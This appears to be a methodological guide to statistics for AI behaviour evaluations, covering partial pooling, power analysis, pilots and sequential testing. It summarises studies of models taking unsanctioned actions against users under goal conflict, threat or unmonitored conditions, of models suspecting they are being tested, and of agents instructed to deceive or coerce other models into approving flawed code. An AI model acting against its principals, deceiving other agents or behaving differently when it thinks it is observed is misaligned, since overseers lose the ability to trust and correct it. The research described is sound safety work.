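The terms with subscripts are *random effects*. The analysis treats the actors' values as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates its width. If the estimated width is small, the actors' estimates shrink strongly towards each other. An analysis with *fixed effects* would estimate each actor's value without reference to the others. The scenario terms also account for the correlation between runs of the same scenario, so the researcher doesn't need a separate design effect.

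In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that most evals need this kind of model because their data are nested, with repeated runs grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain. Their software, from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian versions of the model. It can give usable estimates for groups with fewer than 20 data points because the model also draws on data from the other groups. The researcher has to choose priors and check that the fitting algorithm has converged, which takes more work than a t-test.

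*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. In an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This is encouraging, but shrinkage stabilises estimates whether or not it pulls them towards the right value.

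The logistic model above also assumes that repeated runs of one actor in one scenario behave like independent tosses of the same coin. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek find that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents. They add a parameter for the extra variation, which markedly improves the fit on a maths test and a tool-use benchmark. Leaving out this parameter would make the intervals too narrow.

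### The case for pooling instead of correcting

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model makes most corrections unnecessary. In their view, an effect in social science is almost never exactly zero, so a false positive in the strict sense is nearly impossible. The errors that matter are getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. Corrections address these errors poorly because they widen the intervals without changing exaggerated estimates.

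Partial pooling moves the estimates, and this also makes false differences between cells less likely. If all cells have the same standard error, the z-score for the difference between any two of them becomes:

```
pooled z = unpooled z / √(1 + SE²/SD²)
```

With a standard error of 3.1 and an SD of 2, pooling divides the z-score by 1.84. The interval for the difference between two cells would then exclude zero only if they differed by more than 3.6 unpooled standard errors, instead of 1.96. This threshold depends on how much the cells truly vary, not directly on how many the researcher compares, so it avoids the complaint that adding unrelated tests to a family changes the verdict on the original ones.

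Gelman and colleagues tested the idea with simulations based on a study of coaching for a college entrance exam in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, while the schools' standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. They compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 simulated datasets, then repeated the exercise with more variable effects:

| Standard deviation of true effects | Analysis | Comparisons significant | Significant comparisons with the right sign |
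|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No pooling | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | Partial pooling | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 | No pooling | 12% | 86% |
| 10 | Partial pooling | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, the unpooled analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of datasets, compared with 5% for partial pooling. Partial pooling produced more reliable claims, but far fewer of them.

Pooling doesn't always make an analysis more cautious. When the same researchers compared average maths scores across US states, which differ a lot relative to the uncertainty in each average, they could make more claims about pairs of states with the hierarchical model than with a correction for the false discovery rate. The estimated SD between states was large, so the model shrank the averages very little.

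### Objections to relying on the model

Partial pooling depends on the SD, which is hard to estimate from noisy cells. Suppose the true SD is 2 points and a sweep has 100 independent cells, each with a standard error of 3.1. The estimated SD could easily fall between about 0.5 and 2.8 points. The 8-point cell would shrink to 1.2 points at the bottom of that range and to 4.1 at the top. A Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible SDs, but the result then depends on the prior for the SD, particularly with only five or six actors. Luettgau and colleagues list the choice of prior as a researcher degree of freedom. Refitting the model with several plausible priors is a sensible check.

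A second assumption is that the cells are *exchangeable*, meaning that the researcher has no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. This is doubtful for a mixture of small open-weight models and the newest reasoning models. Suppose the changed prompt has no effect on 18 actors but raises the rate of the behaviour from 10% to 20% in the other two. The effects average 1 percentage point with an SD of 3. With 100 trajectories per arm, a typical estimate for one of the two sensitive actors would shrink from 10 points to about 3.4, which would hide the models that a safety researcher most needs to find.

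Adding terms for the developer or the type of model can help, because each model's estimate then shrinks towards those of similar models. Using a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve also shrinks outliers less. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that complicated structures need more thought. For example, they would not treat the 120 combinations of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups as interchangeable.

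Partial pooling also does not guarantee an error rate. Suppose the changed prompt raises the behaviour by 30 points in 5 of the 100 cells and has no effect in the other 95. A normal distribution fitted to these effects would have an SD of about 6.5 points, so partial pooling would shrink the estimates only slightly. On average, about two of the 95 unaffected cells would have 95% intervals that exclude zero. With Holm's method, at most 5% of such sweeps would contain any false positives.

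How much this matters depends on whether effects of exactly zero are plausible. Gelman and colleagues accept that such effects are plausible in genetics. They also say that a classical correction may be reasonable for a claim about sex ratios at birth, because real differences in those ratios tend to be tiny. Some changes in a behaviour sweep, such as renaming a formatting tag, probably do nothing in most cells.

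Luettgau and colleagues claim more than this argument supports when they say that no adjustment is needed because one model estimates all the parameters simultaneously. The protection against false positives comes from the shrinkage. A single regression with a separate fixed effect for every cell also estimates everything simultaneously, but it would produce as many false positives as 100 separate tests.

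They also treat fully overlapping intervals as support for equivalence. This is risky with little data, because two very uncertain estimates can have overlapping intervals even if the true effects are far apart.

Another recent toolkit, evalstats, is frequentist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces it, concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods. For a sweep with one main question and many exploratory ones, a reasonable compromise is to test the main effect conventionally and use partial pooling to estimate the individual cells.

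### The AI Security Institute's sweep

The study by Järviniemi and colleagues shows the benefits and limits of pooling at a large scale. They asked whether language models act against their users' wishes for strategic reasons, such as protecting themselves, or because of incidental features of the situation. They registered their research questions and analysis in advance, then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments.

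In every environment, they tried to vary the same 12 factors. The six strategic factors were:

- whether the system prompt gave the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted
- whether the model was under threat
- whether humans would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning was supposedly private

The six non-strategic factors were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model wrote its reasoning.

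For each sample, a program drew every factor's value at random, independently of the others, so each sample gave information about all the factors instead of only one comparison. The draws favoured settings that the researchers expected to provoke misbehaviour. For example, a goal conflict appeared in 75% of samples, and each of three instructions against unwanted behaviour in only 5%.

They then fitted Bayesian logistic regressions of this form:

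```
log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)
```

Each c is the contribution of one factor's current value. When they combined several models or environments, they gave each pairing of a model and an environment its own baseline b but used the same c values for all pairings. This pools the effects completely, because the regression has no terms that let a factor's effect differ between models.

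The researchers took more samples where they expected to learn most, so the 253 pairings of model and environment received between 122 and 9,844 samples each. Even so, 74 pairings contain no unsanctioned behaviour. All 678 cases recorded for GPT-5 came from a single environment, in which the model had to notice an incorrect automated decision.

A pairing with no cases can't show whether a factor changes the odds. The prior implied a 95% chance that the odds ratio for a two-valued factor was between 1/16 and 16, and an empty pairing leaves this range largely unchanged. The researchers judged that the results for six of the 23 models mostly reflected the prior, so they left those models out of the model-by-model comparison of strategic and non-strategic factors.

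### What the sweep found

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the regression's predictions, on its own and when added to the other. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement overall, and for 30% to 70% in most of the 17 remaining models. They found no clear trend in this share as models became more capable.

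The split between strategic and non-strategic factors depends on which factors are chosen, as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges. The non-strategic factors also had more possible values, which gave them more chances to fit noise. The researchers didn't correct for this, but they estimate that doing so would raise the strategic share only slightly.

Among the strategic factors, giving the model a goal and creating a goal conflict had the largest effects, with odds ratios of roughly 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. Instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence also had large effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that models were not carefully weighing consequences. But the researchers note that their prompts conveyed this factor more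 subtly than threats or conflicts.

The most consistent trend was that more capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of this trend came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often failed to when there was one. In many of their responses, they asked the user for clarification, which could be ordinary caution.

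The researchers reran the analysis without the four environments, including this one, where the behaviour was easiest to explain innocently. The effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The apparent trend is therefore only weak evidence that more capable models are more inclined to pursue their own goals against humans.

The researchers ran a separate regression for each of the 253 pairings and counted the significant effects, which favours factors with many values. The Bayesian prior doesn't correct for this. Because the prior's width was fixed in advance instead of being estimated from the spread across pairings, it would lower a two-valued factor's z-score by less than 1% in a pairing of average size with a 10% rate.

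The directions of the effects are more informative than the counts. When goals or goal conflicts had a significant effect, they increased the behaviour 92% of the time. False positives would go in each direction about equally often, so chance alone is a poor explanation. However, results from related models and environments aren't independent.

### Why 600,000 samples left the trends uncertain

The 11 environments come from only six base scenarios. Two of these have three variants each, and one has two. To stop the groups of variants from dominating, Järviniemi and colleagues weighted each variant by 1/√n, where n is the number of variants of its base scenario. Three variants together therefore count as much as 1.73 separate scenarios. They would have that effective sample size if their intraclass correlation were about 0.37, but the researchers didn't estimate the correlation. They describe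 the weighting as somewhat unprincipled.

They suggest a better approach in a footnote. Each model would have an overall sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in a particular environment would vary around that value. A huge sample from one environment would count as good evidence about that environment but only one observation of the model's general sensitivity. They didn't use this hierarchical model because it would have needed many more environments to give precise estimates, and designing environments that could accommodate all 12 factors was the main bottleneck.

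The simpler regression has narrower intervals partly because it leaves out this source of uncertainty. Goal conflict varied in only four of the six base scenarios. If its effect on the log odds varied between base scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average odds ratio of 1.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 3.3 for similar scenarios in general, even with unlimited samples from those four. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but the study found large differences between environments, including some with similar themes.

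For trends in capability, the independent unit is the model, and the researchers had only 23, divided into four groups of five or six. Suppose models' sensitivities to a factor had a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log-odds scale. The ratio between the odds ratios of the most and least capable groups would then be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, however many samples each model had.

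Capability is also hard to separate from the developer. All three Meta models are in the least capable group, all three Google models are in the next one, and four of the six models in the third group are from Anthropic. For instance, the effect of irrelevant material in the environment seemed to change as capability increased, but the researchers attribute this pattern to differences between developers. The material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's.

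The regression is also a simplified description of the behaviour. In a small set of pairings examined more closely, adding environment-specific details to the 12 factors explained only about half of the explainable variation. Some models also said they suspected they were being tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 in 30% of the transcripts checked. These suspicions are another reason not to assume that the effects would be the same in real use.

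### Precise averages and imprecise cells

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated how the minimum detectable effect changes at different levels of pooling in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They instructed each of six language models to influence each of three target models through persuasion, deception or coercion, making 18 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both groups, so in one pair it tried to influence another copy of itself. In three of the environments, the target had to review a flawed proposal, such as code with a security hole, and decide whether to approve it. The researchers compared approval rates with those from runs in which they had not told the other model to exert influence.

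They ran each scenario 100 times per arm for each pair. One analysis used all these runs. Another used only runs in which the influencing agent tried the assigned method and followed its other instructions, for which they planned on 40 runs per arm. Power simulations, with a Bonferroni correction at each level, gave these minimum detectable effects:

| Estimate | Tests corrected for | All runs (points) | Filtered runs (points) |
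|---|---|---|---|
| One method, pooled over three review environments and 18 pairs | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| One method in one environment, pooled over 18 pairs | 12 | 4–7 | 5–10 |
| One pair in an environment with three scenarios | 216 | 13–14 | 22 |
| One pair in an environment with two scenarios | 216 | 17 | 28 |
| One pair in an environment with one scenario | 216 | 24–25 | None below 40 |

The headline estimate uses 108 times as many trajectories as a single pair in an environment with one scenario, which would reduce the smallest detectable effect roughly tenfold even without the looser correction. The study can therefore show that a method works on average but still miss large effects in particular pairs, so Smith and colleagues base their conclusions from the filtered data on the pooled estimates.

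The 2-point figure applies to the average over these particular pairs and scenarios. The three review environments contain only six scenarios in total, and the simulation uses an assumed standard deviation of about 3.9 points for the effect of persuasion across scenarios. With that much variation, an analysis of six scenarios couldn't reliably detect an average effect below about 4.5 points for similar scenarios in general, even with unlimited runs and no correction for multiple comparisons.

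Most of the effects they found were much larger. Across the review environments, approval rose by 31 points when an agent was instructed to deceive, 19 when it was instructed to persuade and 6 when it was instructed to coerce. These figures include some effect from giving the target more chances to change its decision, because the comparison runs ended at its first decision. The 6-point average for coercion combines no detectable effect in reviews of data-protection proposals, a 9-point rise in reviews of research methods and a 14-point rise in code reviews. It also includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to coerce in 95% of its runs.

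### When an average misleads

The study's most misleading average comes from a fourth environment, where two agents negotiate a meeting time. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no deal. Instructing it to persuade changed its average score by −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.015. On its own, this precise result suggests that persuasion makes no difference.

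Persuasion greatly changed the negotiations. The influencing agent obtained its preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%, but 34.9% of runs ended without a deal, often because that agent turned down a compromise. The effect on the influencing agent's score was negative in five of the six pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target and positive in seven of the other twelve. More runs would only have narrowed the interval around zero.

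An average also depends on which models the researcher includes. Järviniemi and colleagues weighted their 23 models equally, so the 17 from Anthropic and OpenAI carry most of the weight. That is reasonable for describing those 23 models, but if a factor affects each developer's models differently, adding more models from one company would change the result. An average that weights developers equally, or weights models by how widely people use them, would measure something different.

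The same odds ratio produces different percentage-point changes in models with different baseline rates. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 adds about half a percentage point to a 1% rate and ten points to a 50% rate. To turn a pooled odds ratio into an average change in rates, the researcher has to apply it to each model's own baseline and then average the changes.

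## Planning a sweep on a fixed budget

If the researchers in the running example could plan their 20,000 trajectories again, they would have to decide which effect is worth detecting, what to test first, and how many scenarios to write. The choice of test should come before any decision about runs because it most affects the number of trajectories needed.

### Choosing the question

The researchers start with the smallest effect that would change a decision. Here we keep the two-point rise from 10% to 12%. The table compares four ways to detect it with 80% power.

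| Plan | Trajectories | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 cells, with a Bonferroni correction | 1,827,200 | Which models respond to the prompt, and in which scenario families? |
| Test each of the 20 models, with a Bonferroni correction | 292,200 | Which models respond, averaged over the scenario families? |
| One pooled test, if the effect is the same everywhere | 7,676 | Does the prompt change the behaviour on average? |
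| One pooled test over 100 scenarios, if the effect varies between them | about 15,000 | Does the prompt change the behaviour on average in situations like these? |

The figure of 15,000 trajectories comes from the formula for paired comparisons, assuming that effects vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each of the 100 scenarios needs about 75 runs in each arm. This is cautious because it treats all the variance in the scores as noise between runs. If a fifth of the variance lies between scenarios, as in the earlier examples, pairing removes that part and about 12,000 trajectories are enough.

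The other three totals assume independent runs and a uniform effect, so the totals for cells and models are too low if the effect varies. With the same 5-point spread, testing every cell would take at least 117 scenarios in each scenario family, however many times the researchers ran each one. Testing every model with 200 scenarios would take about 440,000 trajectories.

With 20,000 trajectories, the pooled test is the only realistic choice for an effect this small. The researchers can still estimate each model's response by partial pooling, but they should treat those estimates as exploratory.

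### Scenarios or repeated runs

If new scenarios cost nothing, the best plan is to run each one once per arm and write as many as possible. In practice someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of runs per problem when a new problem has a price:

```
best number of runs = √( (variance between runs / variance between problems)
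                         × (cost of a problem / cost of a run) )
```

For a paired comparison, the relevant variance between scenarios is that of the effect, ω², and every extra run has to happen in both arms. The formula becomes:

```
best runs per arm = √( (σ_A² + σ_B²) / ω² × cost of a scenario / (2 × cost of a run) )
```

With the running example's values, the best number of runs of each scenario in each arm is about 5.6 times the square root of the cost ratio, or about 56 if writing a scenario costs as much as 100 trajectories. The table lists several plans that can detect the two-point effect, with total costs in trajectories.

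| Scenarios | Runs per scenario in each arm | Trajectories | Total cost if a scenario costs 10 trajectories | Total cost if a scenario costs 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 281 | 33,720 | 34,320 | 39,720 |
| 100 | 61 | 12,200 | 13,200 | 22,200 |
| 200 | 21 | 8,400 | 10,400 | 28,400 |
| 400 | 9 | 7,200 | 11,200 | 47,200 |
| 3,120 | 1 | 6,240 | 37,440 | 318,240 |

Having too few scenarios is expensive even when scenarios are costly to write. Going from 60 to 100 saves more than 20,000 trajectories.

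The best number of runs depends heavily on what the researcher is measuring. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repeating them added little. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Repeating problems became worthwhile only when adding a new problem used more of the budget than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem were optimal only when a new problem used as much as about 88 runs.

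A behaviour sweep usually justifies more repetition, because noise between runs can easily hide differences in a small effect between scenarios. The exact number of runs isn't critical. In the programming example, using five runs widens the interval by 1.3% compared with the best plan if problems cost ten times as much as expected, and by 9% if they cost a tenth as much.

Other studies of model evaluation also favour breadth. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed MMLU and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. After a pilot on 30 questions, the best plan was to use the remaining 170 before trying other wordings of the prompt. Once the questions ran out, adding wordings further reduced the error.

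Repeats don't have to be spread evenly across tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method's intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, roughly the same as from doubling the sample.

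### What a pilot is good for

A pilot can test the scenarios and the grader, and roughly estimate the baseline rate and the variances. Suppose the researchers run 2,000 trajectories on 20 scenarios, with 50 per scenario in each arm.

The control arm then has 1,000 trajectories, but with an intraclass correlation of 0.2 they provide only about as much information as 93 independent ones. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilots for medical trials, describes 60 to 100 subjects as reasonable for estimating an event rate, and 93 is within that range. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 16% for a true rate of 10%.

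The spread of the effect is harder to estimate. If its true standard deviation is 5 points, the pilot's estimate could easily fall anywhere from about 2.6 to 6.6 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variance, which makes a weak design look adequate. It recommends adding a margin.

*Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* argues against planning the main study around the pilot's effect estimate, because choosing the effect to plan for requires a judgement about what would matter, which a pilot can't provide. The pilot's estimate is also usually too noisy to predict the main study's result.

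The damage is worst when researchers go ahead only after a promising pilot. Suppose they run a single cell with 100 trajectories per arm and continue only if the gap is significant, which requires a gap of about nine points. A study planned to detect a rise from 10% to 19% needs about 236 trajectories per arm, but it has only 11% power if the true rise is two points. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* describes a similar case, in which planning on an exaggerated effect reduces power from the intended 80% to 19%.

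Advice on evaluating language models sometimes encourages the mistake of calculating a sample size from a small pilot's imprecise estimate. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to calculate the full sample for comparisons in which people choose the better of two models' answers. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, so the calculated full sample is about 731. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, fewer than 70 judgements would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect.

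*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, used effects from its pilot to calculate targets of 55 pairs per model for one outcome and 92 observations per arm for another. The study used 36 tasks with 13 replicates each. Results from the same task were so similar that the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and outcome. At the upper end, 468 results carry only about as much information as 38 independent ones. The paper acknowledges that power depended on the number of tasks, which no calculation had set, and that more replicates wouldn't have helped much.

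### A plan for 20,000 trajectories

The researchers could divide the budget as follows:

- **Pilot:** 2,000 trajectories, to fix faulty scenarios and estimate the variances.
- **Main sweep:** 100 scenarios, 20 from each scenario family, with every model running each scenario four times in each arm. This takes 100 × 20 × 4 × 2 = 16,000 trajectories.
- **Reserve:** 2,000 trajectories, to follow up a surprising result with new runs.

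The primary test averages the difference between the two arms over the 20 models in each scenario, then checks whether the mean of the 100 differences is zero. Each scenario has 80 runs per arm, so the smallest detectable effect is about 1.9 points. The table shows how the power to detect a two-point effect changes if one assumption is wrong.

| Assumption changed | Power |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
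| The effect varies by 3 points across scenarios instead of 5 | 96% |
| The effect varies by 7 points | 68% |
| The rates are 16% and 18% instead of 10% and 12% | 78% |
| The grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity | 78% |

The spread of the effect matters more than the baseline, but it is also the quantity the pilot measures worst. If the pilot's estimate of the spread is near 7 points, using the reserve for new scenarios would help more than using it for extra runs of the old ones.

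The plan treats the 100 scenarios as independent, but they are versions of only five base situations. If half of the variance in the effect lies between base situations, the smallest detectable effect for a claim about new situations would rise to at least 4.7 points. The researchers should either limit the claim to these five situations or write fewer versions of more situations. The claim is also limited to these 20 models. If the effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, generalising to other models would raise the smallest detectable effect from 1.9 to about 2.7 points.

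### Checking the plan by simulation

Power formulas become awkward when the analysis includes many models, correlated scenarios and corrections for multiple comparisons. Researchers can instead use the simulation method from Card and colleagues, which runs the planned test on many simulated datasets and counts how often it detects the effect. For a sweep, the program draws a baseline and an effect for every scenario and model, then generates a yes or no for every planned trajectory. With 1,000 datasets, the power estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points if the true power is 80%.

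Generating the data on the log-odds scale, as in the hierarchical model from the previous section, is safer because adding normally distributed effects directly to the rates would push some scenarios' rates below zero. However, setting the typical scenario to 10% on the log-odds scale gives an average above 10%, because scenarios with high rates pull the average up. The researchers therefore have to adjust the settings until the simulated averages match the rates they want.

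They should also simulate a prompt whose effect varies by 5 points but averages zero. The planned test should give a significant result about 5% of the time. A test that treated all 16,000 trajectories as independent would do so about 16% of the time, so the simulation catches this mistake before anyone pays for the runs.

Pilot data can replace some of the assumed distributions. In an experiment with teams of AI agents, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) adds a known effect and resamples both the differences between teams and the variation within them, which preserves the correlation and skew of the errors. For one comparison in the hardest setting, the smallest detectable effect was 0.38 and the baseline error was 0.28, so the design couldn't reliably detect even an intervention that removed the error completely.

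Any weakness in the pilot carries over to the simulation. Smith and colleagues based their calculations on a pilot of persuasion and coercion in one of their environments. If results for deception or in the other environments were more variable, the smallest effects the sweep could detect would be larger than they calculated.

### A factorial study of coding-agent instructions

A *factorial* design varies several factors in one experiment, so some runs can serve more than one comparison. McMillan (2026) used one in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* to study files of project instructions for coding agents. Each file included an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote with a particular comment. McMillan varied the file's length, the instruction's position, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction.

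Testing every combination would have taken 120 conditions. McMillan chose 24, including one with no configuration file, and ran each 50 times on the main codebase, for 1,200 sessions instead of 6,000. This meant giving up most of the possible interactions to concentrate on the four main effects and three interactions. Further runs with another codebase and other models brought the total to 1,650 sessions.

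McMillan estimated power by simulation, using simr, an R package for models with random effects. The results for 50 runs per condition were:

| Factor | Power to detect a 10-point shift |
|---|---|
| Contradicting instruction | 99% |
| Position | 99% |
| Number of files | 82% |
| File length | 70% |

For a 15-point shift, power was at least 98% for every factor. McMillan attributes the low figure for file length to its four levels, which require a more demanding test than two levels would. That can't be the whole explanation, because position had five levels and 99% power.

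McMillan based the simulation on the study's own main dataset, so it describes how sensitive the finished design was and can't have been the reason for choosing 50 runs. The simulation used shifts of 10 and 15 points rather than the observed effects, so it avoids the circularity of some post-hoc power calculations.

None of the seven planned contrasts was significant. McMillan says the intervals for position and number of files rule out effects above about 6 points, but this seems too strong. The largest difference between positions was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so the interval extends to nearly 12 points. The design could detect large effects of file structure, but the results don't rule out moderate ones.

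### Software

Two recent Python libraries make power calculations easier for evaluation researchers. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces one of them, sk-power, which simulates evaluations, estimates minimum detectable effects and assesses how reliable a reported improvement is. Its interface follows that of scikit-learn, which most machine-learning researchers already know.

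The evalci library by Chandrahas takes a table with one row per model and item and returns intervals, tests and corrected comparisons. Its power function uses either the formula for two independent rates or a simulation in which some items are hard or easy for both models. Chandrahas describes the simulation's correlation setting as simplified and its results as indicative. As the paper describes them, neither option lets the effect vary between scenarios, which was the most important assumption in the plan above. For a sweep with many models and scenarios, simr or a custom simulation is a better fit.

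### A detectable effect that doubled

A plan made with software can still be wrong if an input is wrong or a formula is applied carelessly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose an experiment on why AI agents fail in long tasks. Researchers would pause an agent partway through, change its record of the earlier steps, and let it continue. If correcting earlier errors in the record made success more likely, those errors would be part of the cause of failure.

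An earlier draft claimed that the main experiment could detect differences of 4 to 5 points. The published version corrects this to 8 to 10 points. Nobody has run the experiment, so the mistake did not affect any data.

The plan has 288 frozen states from 144 tasks, with three runs of each state in each arm. That makes 864 trajectories per arm, or six per task. The assumed intraclass correlation is 0.2, so the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 and the effective sample size is about 430. Pakhomov and Nijkamp use a range of 400 to 550. With success rates near 50%:

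```
standard error = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 430) ≈ 3.4 points
minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × 3.4 ≈ 9.5 points
```

Even if all 864 trajectories per arm were independent, the smallest detectable difference would be about 6.7 points, so ignoring the correlation among trajectories can't fully explain the original claim. Comparing the arms within each state might lower this figure, but the calculation doesn't include that reduction because nobody has measured how strongly the arms' results are correlated.

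After the correction, Pakhomov and Nijkamp say the study's tests of whether some effects agree to within 5 points would need about 1,500 effective pairs. Running the same 144 tasks more times couldn't provide that many, because with a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, they are worth at most 720 independent trajectories. At six trajectories per task, the experiment would need about 500 tasks. The correction had a larger effect on the smaller experiments meant to replicate the main one. The smallest effects they could detect rose from roughly 8–12 points to 20 or more.

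### Screening many cells and confirming a few

Sometimes the purpose of a sweep is to find the few cells with a large effect. A *two-stage design* screens every cell using a small part of the budget, then spends most of the rest on the promising ones.

Suppose the changed prompt raises the rate of the behaviour from 10% to 20% in 5 of the 100 cells and has no effect in the rest. With independent runs and a Bonferroni correction, a single-stage sweep needs 467 trajectories per arm in every cell to detect these effects, or about 93,000 in total.

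A screen with 100 trajectories per arm uses 20,000 trajectories. If the researchers keep every cell in which the behaviour rises by at least five points, they will keep about 4 of the 5 real effects and about 14 of the other 95 cells. They then collect 456 new trajectories per arm in each of these 18 cells and correct for 18 tests. The two stages together use about 36,000 trajectories, and each real effect has a 78% chance of passing both.

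The confirmatory test must use only the new runs, because the screen selected cells partly on chance variation in their results. New scenarios from the same family are better still, because they also test whether the effect extends beyond the original scenarios.

Screening doesn't help with small effects, because the same screen would discard about 71% of cells with a two-point effect. For human comparisons of models, Lee proves that when all types of prompt are similarly informative, no way of concentrating the judgements does substantially better than spreading them in proportion to how common each type is. Two-stage screening helps only when a few types carry most of the signal, which was not the case in most of the datasets Lee examined.

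A screen can also remove scenarios that are useless for comparing models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only scenarios on which at least one of nine models has a success rate between 20% and 80%. Its first stage uses 14 runs per model instead of the full 40. A model with a true rate of 20% would fail all 14 runs 4.4% of the time, so the screen rarely discards a useful scenario. The saving was at least 11% in three of four categories, which is modest because many scenarios still needed all 40 runs.

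*Alignment Backfire* (2026) used two stages to separate exploration from confirmation. The researchers first planned 480 runs of groups of AI agents in 16 languages, under two conditions. After analysing these runs, they registered their hypotheses and planned 720 more under three intermediate conditions. The registration clearly records which predictions came before the new data. But a test of the trend across all five conditions would still be only partly independent, because the researchers had already seen the results for the conditions at both ends.

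### Stopping early without raising the error rate

Researchers can also run fewer trajectories by stopping when the answer is clear, but they must correct for the repeated checks. Five uncorrected checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%, as in the earlier example, and more checks raise it further. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models with 200 checks. Standard methods wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% when used once at a planned point.

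*Group-sequential* designs fix the number of looks in advance and use stricter thresholds. Two common versions come from clinical trials. The Pocock version uses the same threshold at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict early and close to 5% at the end. For five looks, the thresholds are:

| Share of the data collected | Uncorrected p-value | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
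| 20% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| **Overall false positive rate** | **14%** | **5%** | **5%** |

To keep 80% power, researchers need a maximum sample about 23% larger under a Pocock design, or 3% larger under O'Brien–Fleming, than for a test with no early looks. If the effect is as large as planned, both designs use roughly a fifth fewer trajectories on average than that test. O'Brien–Fleming is usually the better choice for a sweep because it requires very few extra trajectories if the researchers need the full sample.

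If the looks may not come at equal intervals, the researchers can use an *alpha-spending function*, which sets how much of the 5% they may have used by each point. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) gives the O'Brien–Fleming version, where t is the share of the planned data collected:

```
error spent by t = 2 − 2Φ(1.96 / √t)
```

Halfway through, this allows a total error of about 0.6%. The function gives the cumulative error, so software has to calculate the threshold for each look after accounting for the earlier looks.

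*Always-valid* methods let the researchers check as often as they like and stop for any reason. They replace the confidence interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point simultaneously. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations of how AI models work internally, gives a simple construction that spends a little of the error rate at each observation:

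```
αₙ = 6α / (π²n²)
half-width after n observations = √( ln(2/αₙ) / (2n) )
```

The values of αₙ add up to α, so the chance that any of the intervals misses the true rate is at most 5%. But the intervals are much wider in this simple version. After 1,000 independent trajectories, the interval extends 9.5 percentage points either side of the observed rate, compared with 1.9 points for an ordinary interval around 10%.

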